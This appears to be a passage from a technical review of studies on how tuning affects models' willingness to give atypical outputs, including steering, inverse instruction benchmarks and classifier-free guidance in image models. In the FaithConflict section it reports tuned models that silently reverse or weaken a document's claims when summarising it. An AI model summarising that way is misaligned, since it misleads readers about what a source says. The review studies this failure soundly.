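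A second dataset also complicates the explanation. Dierking and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with political questions from Pew surveys, training the model towards the majority view of either very liberal Democrats or very conservative Republicans. Steerability fell from 46% to 31%, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%. If losing recognition were the main cause of the drop in steerability, both should have fallen. Recognition training still raised steerability to 66%, well above the original 46%, so the finding that this training helps looks firmer than the explanation for it.

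### Steering with examples

A user can also steer a model by showing it examples instead of describing a perspective. Sorensen and colleagues tested this with Spectrum Suite, a collection of more than 90 tasks from over 40 data sources. In many of the tasks, the model gets several of one person's answers and has to predict the next one. To do well, it must adapt to that person instead of giving the answers it would otherwise predict.

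The researchers compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, a control that the value experiments lack. They tried three prompt formats on the tuned models and kept the best result for each model, which should, if anything, favour the tuned models. As a second control, they ran the same procedure on eight ordinary tests of ability, where the tasks have right answers and the examples only remind the model how to do them.

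| Comparisons of a tuned model with its base model | Tuned worse | No clear difference | Tuned better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering tasks with fixed options (accuracy) | 35 | 33 | 7 |
| Ordinary tasks with examples (accuracy) | 2 | 13 | 8 |
| Steering tasks with free text (fit to the real text) | 117 | 25 | 2 |

The first two rows each add up to one less than the totals Sorensen and colleagues report (76 and 24). Two of the seven improvements came from predicting which chatbot answers a person would prefer, which is close to what instruction tuning trains a model to do.

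The contrast between the first two rows suggests that weak ability probably isn't the explanation. The tuned models could still learn from examples when the task had one right answer, and they did worse mainly when the examples described an individual or an unfamiliar distribution. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that tuning may give models expectations that examples can't easily override, or that it trains them too heavily on tasks with one right answer. They leave testing these ideas to future work.

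On many tasks, the tuned models were only slightly less accurate than the base models. In predicting individuals' answers to the World Values Survey, Gemma's accuracy fell from 42.1% to 40.4%, Qwen's from 41.1% to 40.6% and Llama's from 41.6% to 39.4%. The probabilities changed much more. Gemma's average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the real answer, rose from 1.50 to 4.10, which means that the typical probability fell from 22% to less than 2%. When the tuned model was wrong, it gave very little probability to the person's actual answer.

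This matters to anyone simulating a population, because minority answers nearly vanish. It is weaker evidence about whether users can override a model's tendency towards typical answers, since nobody in these tests explicitly asked for an unusual one. The model had to infer from examples what was wanted, and a model that infers badly might still follow a plain instruction.

### Instructions that oppose a habit

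In *Inverse IFEval*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) tested models on plain instructions that go against common conventions. They looked for standard patterns in fine-tuning data, such as writing advice as a list or adding comments to code, and wrote instructions that reverse them. The benchmark has 1,012 questions of eight types, half in English and half in Chinese. One question asks for ten pieces of advice on building a good physique, written without paragraphs, numbers or bullet points. Another gives the model ten easy questions and tells it to get exactly five right.

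Some of the eight types don't test atypical requests. "Question correction", for example, gives the model a sum whose right answer is missing from the options and rewards it for pointing this out. The user hasn't asked for anything unusual, so this tests whether the model notices an error. The table therefore gives the overall English score and the scores for the four types in which the user most clearly asks for an unusual output.

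| Model | Overall | Code without comments | Unconventional format | Deliberate errors in the text | Deliberately wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (high reasoning) | 76% | 83% | 68% | 88% | 79% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 74% | 84% | 73% | 84% | 75% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 54% | 80% | 58% | 57% | 58% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% | 83% | 45% | 45% | 31% |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 40% | 85% | 22% | 36% | 22% |
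| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34% | 72% | 30% | 38% | 0% |

Every model in the table did fairly well at leaving out code comments, even those that did badly on other requests. This request goes against a habit, but programmers often make it, and it only requires leaving something out. The word "without" isn't enough to cause a failure, since Qwen3 Instruct did fairly well here but mostly failed the formatting requests, which are also prohibitions. The scores for individual types of request are rough because the samples are small. Only 41 of the English questions ask for an unconventional format, so chance alone could move a score by ten points or more.

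Models that reason before answering usually did better. Zhang, Lei and colleagues think that reasoning lets a model overcome a preference for common instructions acquired in fine-tuning. Some of these tasks may instead simply be hard without reasoning. To get exactly five of ten questions right, a model has to decide which ones to miss and keep count. This would also explain why reasoning didn't improve results on comments, where there is nothing to plan. The Thinking and Instruct versions of Qwen3 also had different training, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference.

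General weakness at following instructions doesn't explain the low scores. Qwen3-235B Instruct ranked fifth of fifteen models on the ordinary IFEval but last on the inverse version, where the constraints oppose conventions.

Newer models score somewhat higher. ByteDance Seed's *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026) lists 80.6 for Gemini 3 Pro, 80.3 for Seed1.8, 78.9 for GPT-5, 75.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Part of the apparent progress comes from how the test was run, because GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both score three to four points higher here than their average over the two languages in the original study. ByteDance Seed also helped to create the benchmark, so its model may have had an advantage. Later models have replaced all five, and today's best scores are probably higher.

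The larger problem is that *Inverse IFEval* doesn't test any base models. Zhang, Lei and colleagues take Qwen3 Instruct's low scores as evidence that the test reveals habits from fine-tuning. But the models that score best are also tuned, often more heavily. Base models might do just as badly, since most advice on the web also comes in lists or paragraphs. The benchmark shows that some tuned models override unusual requests, but it doesn't show that tuning is the reason.

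### Small models that answer correctly when told not to

In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) gave five sizes of Qwen3.5 the same questions with two instructions. The normal instruction checked the models' ability by asking for the right option in a multiple-choice question, the true sentiment of a text, or the answer to a maths problem. The conflicting instruction asked for a wrong option, the opposite sentiment, or twice the answer.

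Their failure rate counts only questions that the model got right under the normal instruction:

$$\text{failure rate} = P(\text{correct answer under the conflicting instruction} \mid \text{correct under the normal one})$$

A model therefore can't appear to follow the instruction just because it doesn't know the answer. The table gives results for RACE-Middle, a set of school reading questions with four options, and Rotten Tomatoes, a set of film reviews to classify as positive or negative. Each figure is an average over three wordings of the instruction.

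| Model size (billion parameters) | Reading: normal accuracy | Reading: failure rate | Reviews: normal accuracy | Reviews: failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 70% | 96% | 82% | 94% |
| 2 | 81% | 98% | 85% | 84% |
| 4 | 91% | 81% | 89% | 37% |
| 9 | 93% | 25% | 90% | 50% |
| 27 | 95% | 4% | 92% | 9% |

The smallest models almost always gave the correct answer even when told not to, while the largest nearly always followed the instruction. According to Farajidizaji and Raina, the five models share an architecture and a tuning recipe and differ mainly in size. The same kind of tuning therefore produced both results, which suggests that the small models failed to follow the instruction mainly because of limited ability.

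The way the researchers collected answers makes this more plausible. They switched off the models' reasoning and, for reading questions and reviews, looked only at the first token of the answer. A model had to work out the right option, reject it and choose another without writing anything down. A small model may be able to do only the first of these in one step. The failure rates could be much lower with reasoning switched on.

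Medium-sized models were very sensitive to how the instruction was worded. On a set of sentences from financial news, the 9-billion-parameter model failed 57% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points across the three wordings. At least one wording must have worked well and another hardly at all, so a test with a single wording could have produced either result.

Bigger was not always better. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems, the failure rate rose from 5% at 9 billion parameters to 18% at 27 billion. (For the two smallest models, this dataset gives little information, since they solved fewer than 10% of its 180 problems under the normal instruction.)

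Here too, the study includes no base models. Pretraining data contains many texts in which a question and "Answer:" are followed by the right answer, so the habit could easily come from pretraining. Tuning may even have weakened it.

### Documents that contradict what a model believes

Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, tested models at several stages of tuning by asking them to summarise documents, some of which made claims the models would consider false. The right response is to summarise the document's claims accurately, whether or not they are true. The researchers still count a summary as faithful if it adds a separate warning.

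Their dataset, FaithConflict, contains 940 pairs of documents. Both documents in a pair use the same template, which presents a claim as the conclusion of a large study. One version of the claim agrees with what models believe and the other contradicts it. The main measure is the difference between the two faithfulness rates:

$$\text{FaithGap} = P(\text{faithful} \mid \text{agreeing document}) - P(\text{faithful} \mid \text{contradicting document})$$

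This is the same kind of gap as the one between typical and atypical requests. With the direct prompt, all 22 checkpoints were close to perfect on agreeing documents, which shows that they could write a faithful summary. Yet every checkpoint was less faithful to the contradicting documents, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points.

The gap grew most at the DPO stage. In Tulu-3 70B, an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI, it rose from 4.2 points after supervised fine-tuning to 31.2 after DPO. It rose from 6.3 to 26.1 in the 8-billion-parameter version, and from 5.0 to 11.3 in a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards did not reverse the increase in the Tulu-3 models. The gap was 31.4 points in the finished 70B model and 23.2 in the finished 8B model.

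When Zahraei and colleagues ran a version of the Tulu-3 recipe themselves, supervised fine-tuning produced a gap of 9.7 points and DPO added 12.1. DPO still contributed the most, but the jump was smaller than in the released 70-billion-parameter model, where DPO contributed seven times as much as supervised fine-tuning.

DPO also made the failures harder to notice. On safety-related documents, such as those with false health claims or social stereotypes, Tulu-3 70B's summaries were faithful 91% of the time before DPO and 36% afterwards. The share of summaries that reported the opposite of the document's claim without saying so rose from 6% to 47%.

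#### Safety training as an explanation

A developer may want a model to refuse some of these documents or to add a warning. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the largest gap with the direct prompt, refused 47% of the contradicting safety-related documents and reversed the claim in only about 1%. Few developers would want a summary that reverses a claim without telling the reader, so the Tulu-3 result is unlikely to be intended safety behaviour, though it could be an unintended side effect.

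To test whether safety data caused the gap, Zahraei and colleagues removed it from their own training run. Most of the overall gap after DPO remained, falling only from 21.8 to 20.2 points. As one would expect, faithfulness on safety-related documents improved, by 7.5 points, but faithfulness on factual and mathematical ones fell slightly.

The preference data probably contributed too. When the researchers rebuilt the DPO pairs so that the faithful summary of a contradicting document was always the preferred one, the gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. The Tulu-3 reward model scored the faithful summary higher in 97% of pairs on subjective topics and 79% of pairs on safety-related ones, although a second way of forming the pairs gave a different result. If the 79% figure is right, about a fifth of the safety-related pairs were misranked in the way that leads to an override under the odds formula.

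#### Rare claims and disbelieved claims

The gap depended strongly on what the document was about. Zahraei and colleagues also asked 19 open-weight checkpoints to answer a question from each document in one sentence. The average gap was 30.6 points for safety-related claims, 9.5 for factual and mathematical claims, and 0.5 for subjective claims, such as political or historical judgements. With the direct summary prompt, every model was faithful to at least 86.6% of the subjective documents.

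Models therefore seem to override a document mainly when it contradicts something they are confident about. An unusual opinion doesn't trigger the same response as a false sum or a false medical claim. Conflict with a confident belief explains this better than rarity alone, but the study didn't vary rarity separately. The two versions of a subjective claim may be about equally common, in which case neither was atypical. A cleaner test would use claims that are rare but not false, such as facts that almost nobody writes about.

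Larger models had wider gaps. In the Llama 3.1 family, the gap was 7.2 points at 8 billion parameters and 26.1 at 70 billion. Larger Qwen3.5 models, by contrast, complied more, but the requests were different. Farajidizaji and Raina explicitly told the models to depart from the truth, whereas a model asked to summarise has to infer that it should repeat a false claim. A larger model is more likely to notice that the claim is false, and it may also be better at obeying an explicit instruction to ignore that.

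An explicit instruction to be faithful raised the larger Llama model's faithfulness by 17.2 points, and the median improvement across fifteen models was 8.8 points. Only five of the fifteen then exceeded 93% faithfulness, and five others got worse. Gemma-3 12B had often summarised a false claim accurately and added a warning. The new instruction prohibited adding any opinion, and the model's faithfulness on documents about social bias fell by 26.3 points. For some models, the failure is therefore partly a reasonable reading of an underspecified request, but others still fail when the request is explicit.

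Asking a model to reason first widened the gap in several cases, including from 26.1 to 40.7 points for Llama 3.1 70B. In *Inverse IFEval*, however, reasoning models did better on unusual instructions. Reasoning may help a model plan an unusual output but also give it more opportunity to judge whether the content is true.

The models made milder errors on real documents. With the direct prompt, seven models summarised 328 social media posts containing health misinformation unfaithfully 37% to 46% of the time. They mostly weakened the claim, for example by turning "confirmed" into "alleged", and almost never reversed it. These posts have no agreeing versions for comparison, so some of the errors may be ordinary mistakes in summarising.

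### Missing base models and fallible judges

The five main studies control for different things, and none has every part of the test described at the start of this section.

| Study | Comparison with an earlier checkpoint | Check of ability | Who scores the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dierking and colleagues | Yes, but not always a base model | Recognition question | Answer probabilities; a judge model for free-form answers |
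| Sorensen and colleagues | Yes, base models | Ordinary tasks with examples | Comparison with people's real answers |
| Zhang, Lei and colleagues | No | Ranking on ordinary instructions | Judge models |
| Farajidizaji and Raina | No | Same questions, normal instruction | Comparison with the known answer |
| Zahraei and colleagues | From supervised fine-tuning onwards | Agreeing version of each document | Judge model |

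Zahraei and colleagues also took a fixed set of faithful and unfaithful summaries written by the finished Olmo 3 7B model and measured how often each checkpoint, from the base model onward, gave the faithful one a better score. Every checkpoint did so more than half the time. Compared with the base model, the finished model preferred the faithful summary less often on safety-related documents, with a sharp dip at DPO, and more often on other topics. But this test only measures preferences between supplied summaries, and a base model asked to write its own might do much worse.

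Judge error can't explain all the findings, because three of the studies got their main results without a judge. In *Inverse IFEval*, better judge models and prompts raised agreement with human experts from 88% to 98%. An error rate of 2% could shift a model's score by about two points, enough to reorder the top models but not to produce the difference between scores of 34% and 76%.

FaithConflict is more exposed to bias from its judge, Qwen-2.5 32B, which is itself a tuned model and reads the same false claims. If the judge tended to mark accurate summaries of those claims as unfaithful, it would create a false gap. In a validation check, the judge's agreement score was 0.952, where 1 is perfect agreement. The gap was also slightly larger when the models had to choose one of three fixed labels for how a statement relates to the document, which leaves a judge very little to interpret.

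## What classifier-free guidance does to variety and prompt-following

Language models lose variety in training, but an image model can also lose it while generating a picture. The usual cause is classifier-free guidance, which deliberately trades variety for picture quality. An earlier method needed a separate image classifier trained on noisy pictures to do this. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) introduced a way to make the same trade with the diffusion model alone.

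### The sampling rule

To train one network to predict noise both with and without a prompt, Ho and Salimans deleted the label from a random share of the training examples. Deleting 10% or 20% of the labels worked about equally well, and deleting half worked worse.A run typically has a few dozen denoising steps. At each one, the sampler takes the network's prediction for the current noisy picture $x_t$ with the prompt $c$, written $\epsilon(x_t, c)$, and its prediction with an empty prompt, $\epsilon(x_t)$, and combines them using the guidance scale $\gamma$:

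$$\tilde\epsilon = \gamma\,\epsilon(x_t, c) + (1-\gamma)\,\epsilon(x_t)$$

Suppose that at one point in the picture the prediction is 0.3 with the prompt and 0.2 without it. At $\gamma = 1$ the sampler uses 0.3. At $\gamma = 7.5$ it uses $7.5 \times 0.3 - 6.5 \times 0.2 = 0.95$, so the prompt's effect on the prediction is 7.5 times as large. (Ho and Salimans write the scale as $1 + w$, so their $w$ is $\gamma - 1$.)

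### The density that guidance is said to target

A noise prediction also indicates how to make a picture more probable. Up to a scaling factor, it is the negative gradient of the log-density of noisy pictures. Combining two predictions therefore combines two gradients:

$$\gamma\,\nabla \log p(x \mid c) + (1-\gamma)\,\nabla \log p(x) = \nabla \log\big[\,p(x \mid c)^{\gamma}\, p(x)^{1-\gamma}\,\big]$$

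By Bayes' rule, $p(x \mid c) = p(x)\,p(c \mid x)/p(c)$. Substituting this into the bracket and dropping $p(c)$, which is the same for every picture, gives

$$p(x \mid c)^{\gamma}\, p(x)^{1-\gamma} \;\propto\; p(x)\,p(c \mid x)^{\gamma} \;\propto\; p(x \mid c)\,p(c \mid x)^{\gamma-1}$$

This is the tilted density, which guided sampling is usually said to draw from. The term $p(c \mid x)$ is the probability that a given picture goes with the prompt, so it measures how recognisable the picture is as an example of what the prompt describes. This probability is implied by the gap between the two noise predictions, without a classifier to compute it, and Ho and Salimans caution that a real network's predictions need not match any actual classifier.

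Suppose that, without guidance, a model prompted with "a portrait" draws a studio portrait and a snapshot of a man in his kitchen equally often. The probability that the caption is "a portrait" is 0.9 for the studio portrait and 0.6 for the snapshot. Guidance multiplies the odds of the studio portrait over the snapshot by $(0.9/0.6)^{\gamma - 1}$. At $\gamma = 3$, the studio portrait's share rises from 50% to 69%. At $\gamma = 7.5$, the factor is about 14 and the share rises to 93%.

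Guidance favours the most recognisable picture, which need not be the most common. If the snapshot had been three times as common as the studio portrait, the same factor would still have raised the studio portrait's share from 25% to 82%. Guidance therefore narrows the default outputs to textbook examples of the prompt, which can look different from most pictures of the subject.

### Why real sampling gives a different distribution

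The sampler applies the rule at every noise level, to noisy versions of both distributions, whereas the derivation would be exact if it applied the rule only to finished pictures. Adding noise averages the probabilities of neighbouring pictures, and averaging before raising to a power gives a different result from averaging afterwards. For example, if two neighbouring pictures have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, averaging first gives 0.5, whose square is 0.25, while squaring first gives 0.81 and 0.01, whose average is 0.41. The distributions that guide the sampler at intermediate noise levels are therefore not noisy versions of the tilted density, so the finished pictures do not follow that density.

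Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, credit Du and colleagues with first observing this mismatch in 2023. They also describe a 2024 result by Bradley and Nakkiran about two standard samplers, one that adds fresh noise at each step and one that does not. With the same guidance, they produce different distributions, and neither is the tilted density. The tilted density is still a useful rough guide to which pictures become more likely under guidance, but the probabilities it gives can be far off.

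### Three stages of a guided run

In *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models*, Jin, Shi and Gu (2025) track how sampling proceeds for a prompt whose images form several modes, such as different bathroom layouts. They model each mode as a narrow Gaussian and the unprompted distribution as one broad Gaussian, and find that sampling has three stages.

**Direction shift.** Early in sampling, noise hides everything except the average of all the modes, weighted by their size. Guidance moves samples towards this average faster and shifts their target beyond it, to a point $\gamma$ times as far from the origin. The weighted average lies closer to the larger modes, so the overshoot moves more runs into the regions around them.

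**Mode separation.** As the noise fades, each run moves toward one mode. For two modes, Jin and colleagues prove that runs within a certain region still reach the smaller one, and that this region does not depend on $\gamma$. Guidance therefore doesn't eliminate the smaller mode at this stage, but few runs are in that region after the direction shift.

Near the end of sampling, guidance pulls each run more strongly towards the centre of the mode it has reached. Two runs in the same mode therefore finish closer together than they would without guidance, so their fine details vary less.

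If this is right, strong guidance loses rare kinds of picture early in a run and small variations late. Jin and colleagues illustrate the early loss with the prompt "A view of a bathroom that is clean". Strong early guidance gave mostly large windows and cool colours, while weak early guidance gave more varied layouts and palettes. To illustrate the late loss, they started runs from identical noise and added small disturbances halfway. With strong late guidance, the finished pictures of a futuristic city had a mean squared difference of 0.0025, compared with 0.0103 when guidance stayed weak. Each illustration uses only one prompt, so the two are weak evidence about prompts in general. The theorems prove that the stages exist but don't give the noise level at which each begins, so they can't predict how much variety a given guidance scale will remove.

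### An exact solution for a simple case

Pfrommer and colleagues obtain the exact guided distribution for a similar setting. The unprompted distribution is a single Gaussian with mean $\bar\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The prompted one has several modes with means $\mu_k$, shares $\pi_k$ and the same covariance, all equally far from $\bar\mu$. The guided distribution in $n$ dimensions is then

$$p_\gamma(x \mid c) = W_\gamma(x) \sum_k \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}\big(x;\ \bar\mu + \gamma(\mu_k - \bar\mu),\ \gamma\Sigma\big), \qquad W_\gamma(x) = \gamma^{n/2} \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\gamma-1}{2\gamma}\,\lVert z(x) \rVert^2\Big)$$

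where $z(x)$ is the starting noise that leads to the picture $x$, with its length measured relative to $\Sigma$. The sum is an exaggerated version of the prompted distribution, with each mode $\gamma$ times as far from the unprompted average. The sampler would produce exactly this sum if its starting noise had $\gamma$ times the usual variance. With ordinary noise, it starts too close to zero too often, and the factor $W_\gamma$ accounts for this. It gives the most extra weight to the zero-noise sample, the picture that the sampler produces from a start of all zeros.

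Their one-dimensional example has two equally common modes at −3 and 3, each with a variance of 1, and an unprompted distribution centred on 0. At $\gamma = 7.5$, the exaggerated modes are centred on ±22.5. The factor $W_\gamma$ pulls the outputs inwards, so by the formula the typical output is at about ±20. Outputs still split evenly between the two modes because the example is symmetrical.

The same reasoning covers unequal modes. If the modes are well separated and the rarer one has a share $m$ without guidance, its share with guidance is

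$$\Phi\big(\sqrt{\gamma}\;\Phi^{-1}(m)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The table compares this with the tilted density for the same two modes at $\gamma = 7.5$.

| Rarer mode's share without guidance | Share under the tilted density | Share under exact guided sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 4.6% | 24% |
| 30% | 0.2% | 7.5% |
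| 10% | less than 0.0001% | 0.02% |

In this example, both modes are equally likely without the prompt, so the mode that is more common with the prompt is also the more recognisable one. Guided sampling suppresses the rarer mode much less than sampling from the tilted density would, but a mode that started at 10% still becomes too rare for a user to notice.

Pfrommer and colleagues describe the collapse as bounded, because $W_\gamma$ never becomes narrower than a Gaussian with the covariance of the original modes, however large $\gamma$ is. This limits how tightly outputs can cluster around the zero-noise sample. The bound doesn't preserve a rarer mode's share of outputs, because guidance also moves the modes apart, and in the formula above any share below 50% tends to zero as $\gamma$ grows.

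The two theories disagree about variation within a mode. Jin and colleagues predict that it shrinks, but in the one-dimensional example the range that holds the middle half of each mode widens from about 1.3 to 2.4 at $\gamma = 7.5$. The theories differ because Jin and colleagues assume that each mode is narrower than the unprompted distribution, which creates the extra inward pull at the end of a run, while Pfrommer and colleagues give both the same covariance. Pfrommer and colleagues call their own assumption unrealistic, so Jin and colleagues' three-stage account is more plausible on this point.

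#### Tests on large models

Pfrommer and colleagues tested their predictions on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the 9-billion-parameter FLUX.2-klein, and two smaller models they trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. They generated 10,000 pictures per prompt at each guidance scale. As $\gamma$ rose, each cluster of pictures moved along the predicted line away from the unprompted average, with no net movement in random directions. The clusters also became lopsided towards the centre, as $W_\gamma$ implies.

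Another test used prompts that produce two kinds of picture about equally often, such as an animal facing left or right. With FLUX.2-klein, the share of pictures that matched the zero-noise sample grew as the guidance scale rose from 1 to 12, though both kinds still appeared. The tilted density can't easily explain this, since an animal is equally recognisable facing either way. The default can therefore depend on arbitrary details of the model and sampler, even when neither option is more common, more recognisable or more popular with raters.

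The size of this effect is less certain. The paper's main chart shows the five prompts with the largest increases, from 29 that passed an initial screening of 54. All five began close to an even split, where the theory predicts the mildest collapse. By the formula above, a mode that starts at 45% should still have 33% at $\gamma = 12$, so its survival is weak evidence about whether a mode that starts at 10% would survive. Starting from exactly zero noise often produced broken pictures, so the researchers approximated it by removing only the coarse structure from ordinary noise.

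### What happens as the guidance scale rises

Ho and Salimans measured the trade-off on ImageNet with two scores, using 50,000 pictures at each guidance scale. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the overall statistics of generated and real pictures, so it gets worse both when pictures look wrong and when they lack variety. The Inception Score rises when a classifier recognises individual pictures with confidence, so it roughly measures how well they match their labels. The table gives results for pictures of 128 by 128 pixels with 256 sampling steps.

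| Guidance scale γ | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no guidance) | 7.3 | 82 |
| 1.1 | 4.5 | 106 |
| 1.3 | 2.4 | 158 |
| 2 | 7.9 | 298 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 377 |
| 5 | 21.5 | 421 |

A little guidance brought the pictures closer to real ones on both measures, so the unguided model was not an ideal baseline. Some of the variety at $\gamma = 1$ probably came from malformed pictures, just as wrong answers inflate a base model's variety in text. Above 1.3, the pictures became steadily more recognisable, but their overall distribution moved away from that of real pictures. FID alone doesn't distinguish lost variety from other distortions, such as the saturated colours Ho and Salimans noticed at high scales.

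Recall and the Vendi Score measure variety more directly. Li and colleagues report both for Stable Diffusion 1.4, keeping the guidance scale at 7.5 and varying how much of the sampling process used guidance.

| Part of the process with guidance | Recall | Vendi Score | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.503 | 4.27 | 0.831 |
| 80% | 0.564 | 4.59 | 0.826 |
| 60% | 0.593 | 4.74 | 0.819 |
| 50% | 0.603 | 4.86 | 0.810 |

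Each reduction in guidance increased variety, with a small drop in precision, the share of generated pictures that resemble real ones. The model and prompts stayed the same, so guidance must have caused the difference in variety. Li and colleagues also measured the gap between the model's predictions with and without the prompt at the start of a run, for 1,000 prompts. Guidance multiplies this gap, and prompts with a larger gap tended to give less varied pictures (a rank correlation of −0.4).

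Their results for a newer model, Stable Diffusion 3.5, include the CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt using a network trained to pair pictures with captions. Limiting guidance to some of the steps raised the Vendi Score from 1.80 to 1.96, out of a possible 4, and lowered the CLIP score only from 34.04 to 33.92. On these prompts, guidance at the other steps therefore reduced variety and improved the match only slightly.

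Prompt match doesn't keep improving as the guidance scale rises either. Jin and colleagues tried four guidance scales, running the network only ten times per picture. They scored the pictures with CLIP (values here are divided by 100) and with ImageReward, a reward model that combines prompt match with general appeal.

| Guidance scale γ | CLIP score | ImageReward | FID | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
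| 3 | 0.320 | 0.894 | 28.3 | 1.066 |
| 5 | 0.322 | 0.806 | 29.3 | 1.101 |
| 7 | 0.319 | 0.553 | 32.9 | 1.105 |
| 9 | 0.313 | 0.223 | 39.0 | 1.081 |

The CLIP score peaked at $\gamma = 5$ and then fell, while ImageReward fell from the start. Much of the decline came from taking so few steps. With twenty evaluations instead of ten, the CLIP score at $\gamma = 9$ recovered to 0.320 and ImageReward to 0.820. The sweep begins at $\gamma = 3$, so it doesn't measure any improvement from turning guidance on.

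The diversity score rises slightly and then falls, whereas the theory leads one to expect a steady decline. Jin and colleagues mark lower scores as better in one table and higher scores as better in another, although their discussion treats higher scores as more varied. The diversity score is weaker evidence than Li and colleagues' recall figures.

### Explicit requests for unusual attributes

The tilted density has the same form as the optimum of preference tuning, with the prompted model as the starting distribution, $\log p(c \mid x)$ as the reward, and $1/(\gamma - 1)$ as $\beta$, which is about 0.15 at $\gamma = 7.5$. But this reward depends on the request. A preference reward may give every dark picture a low score, whatever the user asked for, whereas guidance favours pictures that are recognisable as what the prompt describes. This narrows the range of pictures for a prompt like "a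 portrait", but it should make anger more likely when the prompt is "an angry man".

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Insights for Diffusion Guidance*, prove both effects for a simplified model in which each class of pictures is one Gaussian. From the same starting noise, the guided output is always at least as likely to belong to the requested class as the unguided one. The guided distribution is also never more spread out, as measured by entropy. The first result requires the centres of the classes to lie in largely unrelated directions, but it doesn't require the requested class to be common. This is good theoretical support for the idea that guidance helps with rare requests, but the proof also assumes that the network's predictions are exact, and for rare requests they may not be.

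What matters is how much the prompt changes the model's predictions. Suppose that, without a prompt, 5% of the model's portraits are angry and 95% are smiling, and that all the portraits of one kind gain or lose equally from the prompt. Under the tilted density, the guided odds are

$$\text{guided odds} = \text{prompted odds} \times \left(\frac{\text{prompted odds}}{\text{unprompted odds}}\right)^{\gamma - 1}$$

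The table gives the share of angry portraits for four degrees of understanding.

| What the prompt "angry" does to the unguided model | No guidance | γ = 3 | γ = 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises anger clearly | 20% | 85% | over 99.9% |
| Barely raises it | 6% | 9% | 18% |
| Has no effect | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Lowers it slightly | 4% | 3% | 0.9% |

These figures are only indicative, since real sampling does not follow the tilted density, but they illustrate when guidance should help. In the first row, the unguided model fails four times out of five, and guidance fixes almost all of those failures. In the second, the model has barely learned the combination, so guidance has little to amplify, and most requests still fail even at a high guidance scale. This could easily happen with a subject and attribute that rarely appeared together in training.

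The last row is the worst case because guidance strengthens an error in how the model responds to the prompt. A prompt for a bed without pillows may make pillows more likely if captions that mention pillows usually accompany pictures of them. Increasing the guidance scale would then make pillows appear more often.

Guidance may also exaggerate what the user asked for. In the exact solution by Pfrommer and colleagues, guidance multiplies each mode's distance from the unprompted average, so a request for a slightly underexposed photograph might produce a nearly black one.

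Requests for something intermediate can fail in another way. Wu and colleagues analyse three classes in a row and guide the sampler towards the middle one, as if someone had asked for a mildly annoyed face between a calm one and a furious one. The outputs gather in the middle when guidance is weak, but split towards the two neighbouring classes when guidance is strong and the steps are coarse. In an example with a squared distance of 8 between neighbouring centres, their proof that outputs gather in the middle covers values of $\gamma$ no higher than 2.25 with steps of 0.1, and no higher than about 4.1 with steps of 0.04. The split disappears in the limit of infinitely small steps, so it comes from the sampler's approximation, and more steps should reduce it.

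None of the sweeps described here used prompts chosen for being rare or contrary to fact. Ho and Salimans used ordinary object classes, and Pfrommer and colleagues used prompts such as a red fox in a snowy forest or a teapot on a table. Their results are much stronger evidence that guidance narrows defaults than that it helps with unusual requests. The closest evidence that it helps with unusual requests comes from Teotia and colleagues, who found that a higher guidance scale improved compliance with a named attribute in the one model whose scale they varied.

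Sampling without guidance would roughly indicate which row of the table a request belongs to. If "a portrait of an angry man" produces hardly more angry faces than "a portrait" at $\gamma = 1$, a higher scale is unlikely to help much. But this check is not possible with every model. Pfrommer and colleagues note that developers routinely distil guided samplers, training a single network to reproduce their output, and that such a network inherits any skew that guidance introduced.

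## Testing image models on unusual requests

Researchers have also run paired tests on image models, asking for an ordinary picture and an unusual version of it. In one test, a model tuned partly on an aesthetic reward became much worse at making unattractive pictures on request. Other models tuned on people's preferences still complied. Tuning on a reward for following prompts raised compliance with many kinds of request.

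### Attributes by default and on request

DIMCIM, the benchmark by Teotia and colleagues, gives each model a Does-It score for the variety of its default outputs and a Can-It score for its compliance with requests. Both use a judge model, which takes a picture and a question such as "Does this figure show a metal dining table?" and gives the probability that the answer is yes. The question omits the rest of the prompt because words like "in a living room" made the background affect the answer.

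Let $s(i,a)$ be the judge's probability that picture $i$ shows attribute $a$, and let $A$ be all the attributes of the same type, such as all materials. The score of an attribute over $n$ pictures from prompt $p$ is its average probability minus the average for the other attributes:

$$S(p,a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(i,a) \;-\; \frac{1}{n(|A|-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{a' \neq a} s(i,a')$$

Can-It is the average of $S$ over all prompts that name an attribute, where $a$ is the named attribute. If the prompt asks for a metal table and the judge's averages are 0.8 for metal, 0.3 for wood and 0.1 for glass, metal scores $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$.

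Does-It uses prompts that name no attribute, and equals 1 minus the average absolute value of $S$. If "a table" gives averages of 0.9 for wood and 0.1 each for metal and glass, $S$ is 0.8 for wood and −0.4 for each of the other two. The average absolute value is 0.53, so Does-It is 0.47.

Can-It scores are more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often one fails. A model that fulfils every request will score only 0.4 if the judge gives 0.7 to an attribute that is present and 0.3 to each absent one.

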